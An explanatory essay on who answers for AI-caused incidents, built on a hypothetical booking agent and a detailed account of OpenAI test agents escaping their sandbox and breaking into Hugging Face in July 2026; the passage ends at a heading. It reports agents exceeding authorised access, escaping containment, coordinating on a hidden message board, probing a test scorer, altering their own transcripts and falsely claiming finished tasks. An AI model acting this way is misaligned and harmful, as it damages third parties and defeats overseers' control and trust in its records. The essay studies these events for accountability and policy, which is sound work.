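# Who Answers for AI-Caused Incidents, and Whether Responses Should Be Fixed in Advance

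## What it means to hold someone responsible for an AI-caused incident

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes most of those steps without human approval, so it can do damage that nobody requested. An AI-caused incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour harms, or nearly harms, people, property or computer systems. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from recent AI-caused incidents in which agents reportedly escaped their containment and accessed systems without permission, and examines who or what the law should hold responsible.

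Asking who answers for an AI-caused incident raises three separate questions. Attribution is the factual question of which system acted and who built, ran or directed it. Responsibility concerns who ought to answer for the harm, morally or in law. Liability concerns who must pay for the harm or suffer a penalty for it, which depends on the law of the particular place.

### One incident and its parties

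Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to get her into a Tuesday evening class at her gym. The class is full. The agent finds that the gym's booking software leaves its administrator page open to anyone who types the right address. It opens the page, deletes another member's reservation and gives the place to its user. In the process, it damages the booking data, and the gym has to turn people away for two days.

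The developer, meaning the organisation that trained the underlying model, has never heard of this gym, though it knew that customers would connect its model to web browsers. The operator, which many laws and studies call the "deployer", is the company that runs the booking service. It wrote the agent's instructions, gave the agent a browser and could have barred it from administrator pages. The user typed one sentence and got what she wanted. A software firm sold the gym a product with a security flaw. The gym and its members are the victims, but the gym may have ignored the firm's notice to install a fix. One organisation can have several of these roles, as when a developer runs its own agent on its own machines.

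On the morning after, the gym has only a log entry showing a visit from a rented server. The visitor might have been a person, this agent or another company's agent, so attribution is open. Even if the operator's records settle that, responsibility is still open, because each party can point to what another party did. If everyone agreed on who ought to answer, the law might still make a different party pay. Under vicarious liability an employer pays for an employee's wrong, and under strict liability a party pays although it took reasonable care. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that a society may name someone as accountable who is not directly responsible, because that party can afford to pay, can explain what happened, or heads the organisation.

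### Causal, role and moral responsibility

The word "responsible" is ambiguous, and two people who disagree about the gym may mean different things by it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O": causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

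Causal responsibility is the widest kind. Porter and colleagues adopt a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Here, the open page, the agent's browser, the user's request and the model's tendency to go through open pages together suffice for the damage. If any one of them were missing, the others would not suffice. The developer, the operator, the user, the software firm and the agent therefore all count as causes, and the test does not rank them.

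Role-responsibility covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues consider a role fit to assign only if its description is clear, it suits the context, the person can perform it, and it does not conflict with their other duties. A duty on the gym-goer to watch the agent's every click would meet these conditions poorly, since she bought the service so that she wouldn't have to watch.

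Moral responsibility involves both attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone if she was a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. She is accountable for it, and so deserves blame, if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of one another. The user of the booking agent acted freely, but the break-in isn't attributable to her if she had no reason to expect it. An operator meets all the conditions for blame if it saw its agent get into unlocked administrator pages during testing and released it anyway.

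Liability on this scheme requires both causation and a legal duty. The AI agent can have tasks and can be a cause, but Porter and colleagues assign it no duties or blame, arguing that no legal system treats an AI system as a person and that it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Whether the law should treat AI systems as persons is disputed.

Distinguishing the senses of responsibility matters in practice because blame tends to fall on the person closest to the incident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver, whose job was to take over from the software, was negligent. But she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures, because she pleaded guilty and prosecutors did not charge the Uber division that built the car. Scholars call someone like her, who takes the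 blame for a wider failure, a "moral crumple zone" or, where the burden is legal, a "liability sink".

### Many hands

There are two well-known arguments that nobody may be answerable for a harm of this sort. The older one concerns the number of people involved. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made it about computing in 1996 and later restated it with Cooper and other colleagues. Its first premise, taken from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, is that a person is to blame for a harm only if her faulty action caused it. The second is that organisations produce software, and no single person in them takes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate parts, often on top of other people's code, and the finished program depends on other programs and sometimes on hardware that may itself have failed. The third is that the events closest to a mishap are frequently far from where someone took the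 decision that mattered. It follows that an investigator will often fail to match a fault with a cause, and that no one will step forward.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists factors including software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up on accident reports. The engineers who studied the case found it hard to blame any single person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others.

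Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system's behaviour. A company may now build on a general-purpose model that another company trained, for a use the model's developer never specified, and many people will already have contributed to that model. Agents add more contributors when they interact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that set off one another's behaviour, which spreads responsibility across owners, users and system designers. If the booking agent had got the address of the administrator page from another company's agent, the gym could pursue two operators and perhaps two developers.

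This conclusion is mostly about what an investigator can find out. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that where a shared responsibility is only the sum of individual acts that already have moral weight, dividing it up may be hard in practice but poses no conceptual problem. Cooper and colleagues likewise treat tracing harms from reused models as a technical problem that people can work on. On that view, better records reduce the problem of many hands. They do not remove the case in which every contributor acted acceptably but the combined result was still harmful. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that writers on group decisions also use "responsibility gap" for cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

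### The responsibility gap

In its better-known sense the phrase comes from Andreas Matthias, whose argument would hold even if one person had built the machine alone and kept perfect records. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A person can justly answer for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between courses of action.
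2. With an ordinary machine someone usually has that control. The operating manual fixes what the machine will do and so passes control from manufacturer to operator. If a man burns his house down with a candle that he is using properly, he answers for it; if the candle explodes, the manufacturer does.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts by, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
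4. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control, and to blame anyone for them would be unjust.

Society could avoid the responsibility gap by doing without machines that learn, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic because the tasks are too complex for simpler machines. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer can reply that the lift changed its own settings after it left the factory.

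The argument does not require the system to learn while in use, only that its actions be unpredictable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to present-day agents, on the grounds that the agent lacks legal personhood and neither its developer nor the user who prompted it can predict its actions. An agent may depart from the user's request because it makes an error, because its aims differ from those its developer intended, or because someone else has planted instructions in text it reads.

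The term "responsibility gap" is sometimes also used for a different problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent that keeps running after its owner has died, or whose controller hides behind anonymous shell companies. In these cases someone may well have been answerable, but nobody can find them. This is a failure of attribution, whereas Matthias's gap remains even when everyone involved is known.

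The main reply to Matthias is that people who choose to release an unpredictable system are answerable for that choice. He anticipates this in a footnote, where he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, make the reply central. They deny that there are responsibility gaps at all. They argue that either the harm is blameless, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes a similar argument about the user. It compares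 the user to a principal who appoints an agent, and holds that whoever delegates authority to an autonomous system stays responsible for its foreseeable actions.

The two sides differ over what a person has to foresee. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge does not help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But that statistic is what someone needs when deciding whether to put a lift on the market. Similarly, nobody at the booking company could have predicted a break-in at this gym on this Tuesday, but a company can learn from testing or the news that an agent with a browser and a goal will sometimes go through an open page it should have left alone. What people can be expected to foresee also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who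 released one of the early computer worms, a piece of code that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Surprise may have partly excused him then, but it would not excuse a programmer today.

The reply seems right and narrows Matthias's gap considerably, but it leaves several questions open. The developer released the model, the operator deployed it and the user sent it off, so three parties made the relevant kind of choice, and the problem of many hands returns one step earlier. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the risk was acceptable, no one is to blame, but the gym has still lost two days' trade, and a theory of blame can't settle who should pay for that. Some philosophers doubt that the concept of a gap is sound. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and would replace it with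 two narrower concepts, one about knowledge and one about control. Peter Königs has argued that such gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no sense.

### Deterrence and the pre-committed response

The questions so far concern a harm already done, whereas deterrence is about preventing future harm. To deter an act is to prevent it by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. Suppose a city's gyms announce that any operator whose agent breaks into one of them will lose access to all their booking pages for a year. The announcement deters operators only if they believe it. The credibility of a threat or promise is the degree to which others believe that someone will carry it out. This threat has little credibility because, once a break-in has happened, a ban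 would lose the gyms customers and repair nothing, and operators can work that out.

One way round this problem is a pre-committed response, which a party fixes before any incident so that withholding it afterwards is costly or impossible. The gyms might sign a contract that fines any member who lets a banned operator back in, or install software that imposes the ban automatically. The event or finding that sets off the response is its trigger. Pre-commitment makes the ban more credible but removes the gyms' discretion, so the ban will apply even when the evidence is poor. If a wrongly banned operator retaliates and the gyms answer with something harsher, the result is escalation, in which each side replies with a more harmful step.

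Both ideas depend heavily on accurate attribution. Suppose proper access controls would cost an operator £20,000 and a ban would cost it £100,000. Let *p* be the chance that the operator is banned if it skips the controls, and *q* the chance that it is banned by mistake if it installs them. An operator that cares only about money will install them if (*p* − *q*) × £100,000 is more than £20,000. If *p* is 50% and *q* is 10%, the difference is worth £40,000, which is enough to justify the controls. If investigators are so unreliable that *p* is 30% and *q* is 20%, the difference is worth £10,000, which is less than the controls cost. If *p* equals *q*, no penalty of any size makes the controls worthwhile. The gyms could try to make up for poor attribution with a harsher ban, but in the second case it would have to cost the operator more than £200,000, and a careful operator would then expect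 to lose over £40,000 from mistaken bans. Punishing the nearest person also weakens the incentive to take care. If the whole penalty in a case like the Arizona one falls on the safety driver, the company that designed the car has less reason to design it better.

### The kinds of evidence

The first thing to find out is therefore how often anyone can identify the culprit, and the evidence for this comes from incident investigations. A good investigation can establish which system acted and in what order, as far as the records allow, but who ought to answer for the incident is usually outside its scope. Statutes and court filings show who must pay in a given place, though a complaint contains only one side's allegations until a court rules on them. Proposals by legal scholars are arguments about rules nobody has yet tried. Experiments with mock jurors measure how ordinary people divide blame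 in a written scenario, which matters wherever juries decide cases, but they cannot show that people divide it correctly.

Formal models of responses fixed in advance show exactly what follows from their assumptions, but not whether a real company or government fits those assumptions. Past crises and war games show how real people decide under doubt, but the cases are few and most of the actors are states, so applying the findings to companies requires a separate argument. Companies and governments have also made written commitments about what they will do after an incident, but only their conduct in an actual incident can show whether they will follow through when the facts are unclear and the response is expensive.

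## Incident investigations and what they can establish

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, has the fullest public record of any AI-caused incident. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running in its test environment. For nine days after the agents got in, neither company knew they were OpenAI's.

### The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion

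OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. It put the agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet through flaws in the software that supplied them with code packages. Some went to Hugging Face for material about the test and broke in with the help of login details that people had left exposed online.

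OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the agents' first internet access to 8 July and the first leak of confidential data from Hugging Face's working systems to 11 July. By the time the intrusion ended on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July, its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and on 21 July it told the public that the agents were its own.

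Published accounts say the attack lasted either four and a half days or roughly two and a half, and both figures are right. The longer period includes the agents' preparations on other people's machines, while the shorter one covers only their time inside Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes the summary of a technical timeline that Hugging Face later issued, which lists about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Another passage, reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives the shorter figure. OpenAI's dates fit this explanation, since the first leak came at 04:38 on 11 July, just under 58 hours before the last recorded action. So do the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*,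 which put 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got in.

Accounts also differ by a day on when OpenAI first made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a conference talk. OpenAI's written report is better evidence and gives 17 July.

### What 17,000 recorded events showed

By 16 July Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and identified the weaknesses the attacker had used, the credentials it had taken and the machines it had reached. It had also concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, taking many thousands of separate actions across many short-lived sandboxes. But it did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions.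 The agents were actually running on OpenAI's models, in tests run by OpenAI itself.

Investigators could not identify the model from the events alone, because a victim's log consists mostly of commands, and many different models or a person could have issued the same ones. Hugging Face remarked in its timeline that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. The agents also worked from an application they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal, so the trail led to that customer. The agents logged in with the credentials of real Hugging Face users and encrypted much of what they sent. The model that carried out most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so investigators outside the company had no known samples of its behaviour to compare with the attack.

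When Hugging Face gave the attack records to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. While stopping the attack, it had also recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's application, and the count of 17,600 actions is based on them. The logs gave a much better account of what the agents had done, but Hugging Face still needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents they were.

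### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. On 19 July, agents in its tests were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their unusual requests set off a monitoring tool. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. While cleaning up, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account with an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

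Matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials in public places, where anyone could have copied them. The storage account and server name made coincidence very unlikely. Neither company could have made this comparison alone, and OpenAI made it only because its agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the source might have stayed unknown for much longer.

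A response fixed in advance could target the wrong party. On 16 July, an attack and a victim had been confirmed, but the culprit was unknown. A rule that targeted the apparent source of the traffic would have hit Modal's customer, which was also a victim. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and nothing Hugging Face had published by 16 July ruled out that origin.

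### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI models, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's package software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

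Hugging Face had described "an autonomous AI agent", which is compatible with this account because hundreds of agents that shared tools and worked through the same outside application could easily look like one to the victim. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to two models, mainly the internal prototype, which it had trained to be highly persistent, and to a lesser extent GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full investigation, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5% of the activity.

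The account of the agents' purpose changed as well. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its announcement of 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves. But they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. That difference could matter where blame or a penalty depends on purpose, and only the developer had the records that show it.

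The most important findings for responsibility concern what OpenAI knew beforehand. Its own report contains the following:

- On or around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package software as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
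- On 5 July staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package software. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to its maker.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. The agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The main reply to Matthias is that people who start an unpredictable system are responsible for the kinds of harm they could foresee. OpenAI could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, but by 7 July it had good evidence that agents in this test would break out of the limits it had set.

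No outsider has checked that part of the story. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed terms excluded how well its safeguards worked and how it handled the incident. The period went back to 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that, while drafting and editing, they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

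OpenAI has commercial and legal reasons to describe its conduct favourably. Its account of 27 June is believable because it is embarrassing to the company. Its statement that incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July is harder to assess, because it helps OpenAI and rests on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face's chief executive has said that his company is not taking legal action for now, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, so a lawsuit by the main victim will not force OpenAI to release more records in the near future.

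Even the questions within the agreed scope were hard to answer. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took time to spot, and the investigators cannot rule out that the model misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

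### Who contributed to the intrusion

In this case OpenAI trained the models, ran them and gave them their task. Once investigators knew the source, there was no need to divide responsibility among a developer, an operator and a user, who were three different parties in the gym example. OpenAI had also chosen to switch off the safeguards.

Several others contributed to the incident. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unreported flaws in JFrog's package software, Artifactory, on a copy that OpenAI ran itself. That makes JFrog's product part of the cause but does not show that JFrog was careless, since careful firms also ship software with undiscovered flaws. Modal's customer had put an application online that anyone could use without logging in. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Someone had also left login details for an Organization 1 account in public, and the agents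 used that account for storage.

Hugging Face was a victim of the incident but also contributed to it. Its timeline lists the weaknesses that let the agents get in and spread, including unsafe processing of uploaded datasets, overly broad access rights and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The agents had also found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test, but some of their tasks turned out to be impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these tasks.

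Under the causal test that Porter and colleagues adopt, all of these parties are causes, because each supplied something that this chain of events needed. An investigation can establish this, as well as what each party knew and could have done, which is where they differ most. Nothing in either report suggests that JFrog, the Modal customer or Hugging Face had reason to expect OpenAI's agents, whereas OpenAI had spent two months accumulating evidence about them. Whether OpenAI's conduct fell below the legal standard of care is a separate question.

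### Three comparisons

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within a few days, but some other victims did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude, the company's AI model, had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, with the earliest case dating from April. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed anything. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began reviewing its old test transcripts on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three cases by 24 July. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

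The earliest of these break-ins therefore went unrecognised for about three months, although Anthropic had the evidence in its files throughout. An outside partner also took part in the testing, but Anthropic did not try to divide the blame in public and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

The delay in Australia had a different cause. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew of this in August, and the press reported it in September, so at least a month of the delay came after the developer knew. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a court filing against five AI developers, also lists the intrusion among other incidents.

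No developer has come forward in a case from Taiwan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* describes an intrusion into government systems from 1 to 4 July 2026, in which attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records. They reportedly used a set of agents built on two tools, Hermes and OpenClaw. OpenClaw is open-source and anyone can install it, so identifying it does little to establish who used it. The suspects are hackers with links to China. Taiwan's government has confirmed that the campaign was AI-assisted and came from overseas, but has not attributed it to China.

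These cases can't show how often investigators succeed, because they came to light partly by chance. Hugging Face detected its intruders, OpenAI's agents set off an alarm, and Anthropic searched its files because OpenAI had made an announcement. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the public might have heard of none of these break-ins by the end of July. The court filing cites press reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. This is one side's allegation, but if even a small part of it is true, the well-documented cases are a tiny and untypical sample. They over-represent large American developers that keep records and choose to publish, which makes the apparent success rate too high. If nobody finds an incident's source, it may not even be counted as AI-caused, because it can look like ordinary hacking to the victim.

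### What would have identified the source sooner

Reading existing logs would have helped most in the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases. Anthropic eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), but it had found all three break-ins by the day after it started. OpenAI claims that the monitoring on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it was not using that monitoring in the tests. Logs are less useful where the agent can tamper with them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. All the substitutions the investigators found were small and obvious trials, but they could not rule out that other attempts to alter the records had succeeded. Victims also cannot use a log if they do not know which company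 has it.

Agent identifiers are meant to solve that last problem. An identifier is a mark that an agent attaches to its requests to show who runs it, much as a lorry has a number plate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity one of the priorities of a standards initiative in February 2026. At the gym, an identifier would probably have solved the problem, because the booking agent opened a page and made no attempt to conceal itself. It would have helped Hugging Face much less, because the agents there presented real users' credentials and sent their requests through other people's machines. A mark attached in OpenAI's laboratory would have been lost on the way unless every machine along the route passed it on. Identifiers can also be false. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which someone impersonated an agent's owner, and warns against confusing displayed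 identity with verified authority.

Developers could also register the network addresses from which their agents can reach the internet. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, and a public register might have led it to call OpenAI before 20 July. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name, so it is unclear how many days this would have saved. But most of the evidence pointed to Modal's customer, and a register would have confirmed that mistaken lead. An address identifies the last machine in a chain, so it points to the wrong party whenever an agent takes over someone else's machine. If a registered address triggered a response fixed in advance, attackers could choose who gets punished.

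The effect of a duty to report depends on which events trigger it. A duty to report only confirmed harm to outsiders would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later. It would have mattered more in the Medicare portal case. A wider duty that covered containment failures would have required OpenAI to report by 6 July that agents in a security test had taken control of its package software. A body that received that report and then read Hugging Face's disclosure ten days later would have had good reason to call OpenAI. The wider duty would also produce many reports about events that harmed nobody. Neither duty would help when a developer fails to notice an incident, as in Anthropic's case from April, or when an operator means to do harm and doesn't intend to report it.

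All four measures therefore work best for accidents at companies that are willing to be identified. To identify attackers like those in Taiwan, investigators still depend on ordinary detective work and the attackers' mistakes.

### Agents that set one another off

Identifying the company does not always establish which agent caused what, as the message board shows. One agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and later built the file that made Hugging Face's server release its data. Hundreds of others copied the method within hours. Another agent acted as an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments, which recipients often divided and passed on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this organiser.

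*Agents of Chaos* studied such effects by having twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to cause trouble among six agents. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and control of their own computers. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports eleven cases, including some in which unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. It treats who should answer for the resulting harm as unresolved, and uses the word "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

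The researchers had set up the agents, so they knew who owned each one and which company had supplied its model. This made attribution about as easy as it can be, but responsibility was still unclear. Investigators also have reason to be cautious about evidence from the agents themselves, because several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The study was exploratory and people were trying to provoke failures, so it shows that these problems can happen but not how often they do.

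In the Hugging Face case, which agent did what made little difference to who should answer, because every agent on the board belonged to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues were also able to trace messages to agents. They looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimate from this that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts capture only a little over 90% of that activity because many have gaps. This tracing was possible because one company held the transcripts and agreed to share them. If the agents had belonged to a dozen operators, investigators would have needed all of them to cooperate, including any operator whose records would show that its agent had started the attack.

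## The law in force and the lawsuits of 2026

Under American law, a company in Hugging Face's position can seek compensation on four established grounds: negligence, product liability, vicarious liability and the civil provisions of the computer-crime statutes. All four predate AI agents, and each includes an element that is hard to prove when an agent did the damage. California law matters most because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and plaintiffs have filed three of the four main lawsuits there.

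### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the failure and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable.

Hugging Face could probably prove causation, because OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July and its agents were on the internet the next day. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks OpenAI could argue that the incident was unforeseeable because it had no precedent, but that later defendants could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI's own records weaken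 its argument, since they show that staff had seen signs of agents getting past their limits in May, June and early July.

The hardest thing to prove is what reasonable care required. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports Calo's view that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A claimant would then have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still emerging.

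American courts often approach the question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose OpenAI could have run its existing product monitoring on the tests for $200,000, and that this would have removed a 5% chance of a $10 million intrusion. The expected harm prevented is $500,000, so leaving the monitoring off would have been careless. In a real case the court would need evidence for *P*, and before July 2026 there was no public record of such intrusions to estimate it from.

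Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, nobody needs to inspect its software to establish fault, because careful drivers rarely run red lights. This reasoning would help Hugging Face only partly, since a court would first have to decide that agents rarely escape from a carefully built sandbox. The many escapes reported in 2026 could support either side, because they might mean that every laboratory was careless or that agents can escape even when laboratories are careful.

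The kind of loss is also a problem, because American courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or damage to property. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak. Hugging Face's costs were probably mostly staff time and replaced credentials, and courts haven't settled whether a compromised server counts as damaged property. The gym in the earlier example would face the same objection over its two days of lost trade.

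### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that the defendant supplied a product commercially, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury. These claims appeal to claimants because they may not have to prove carelessness.

Hugging Face would have trouble meeting the supply requirement because the model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, played only a small part. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the prototype as a model that OpenAI "released" in July. OpenAI's technical report contradicts this, and whether the model was released could decide a product claim.

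For agents that companies do sell, it is unclear whether the software is a product, a service or a form of expression. George Mason University (2026) treats this as a central issue in chatbot cases and cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her product claims, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output. Others have since brought product claims over ChatGPT. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* (2026) describes one alleging psychological harm. An agent that breaks into a computer fits the product category better than a chatbot does, because the claim concerns what the software did rather than what it wrote.

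Axios reports that an incident much like the gym example allegedly happened in Australia. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. A booking agent's developer would then have to defend a design that lets agents open administrator pages. But product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, so the gym might still recover little.

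### Why an employee's intrusion would bind the employer

An employer is vicariously liable for legal wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Suppose an OpenAI engineer who was testing security tools had broken into Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. OpenAI would probably have to pay for the engineer's wrong even if it had taken reasonable care and had told staff never to touch other companies' systems, because employers are often liable when employees do assigned work in a forbidden way.

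Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws this contrast in an article quoted by The Straits Times, and says that when an AI agent breaks in, "the law treats it very differently, at least for now". Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another has committed. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes no duties, so it commits no wrong for the company to answer for. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on another's behalf, and calling software an agent does not make it one. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubts that courts are ready to find a state of mind in something that isn't human.

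A company that replaces a security engineer with an AI agent may therefore reduce its liability for the same intrusion. A court could avoid this result by treating the agent as the company's tool and the intrusion as the company's own act, just as someone who writes a computer worm is responsible for the computers it enters. But wrongs such as unauthorised access usually require intent or knowledge, and if the agent is only a tool, the claimant has to show that the company's staff had that intent or knowledge.

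### Intent in computer-crime law

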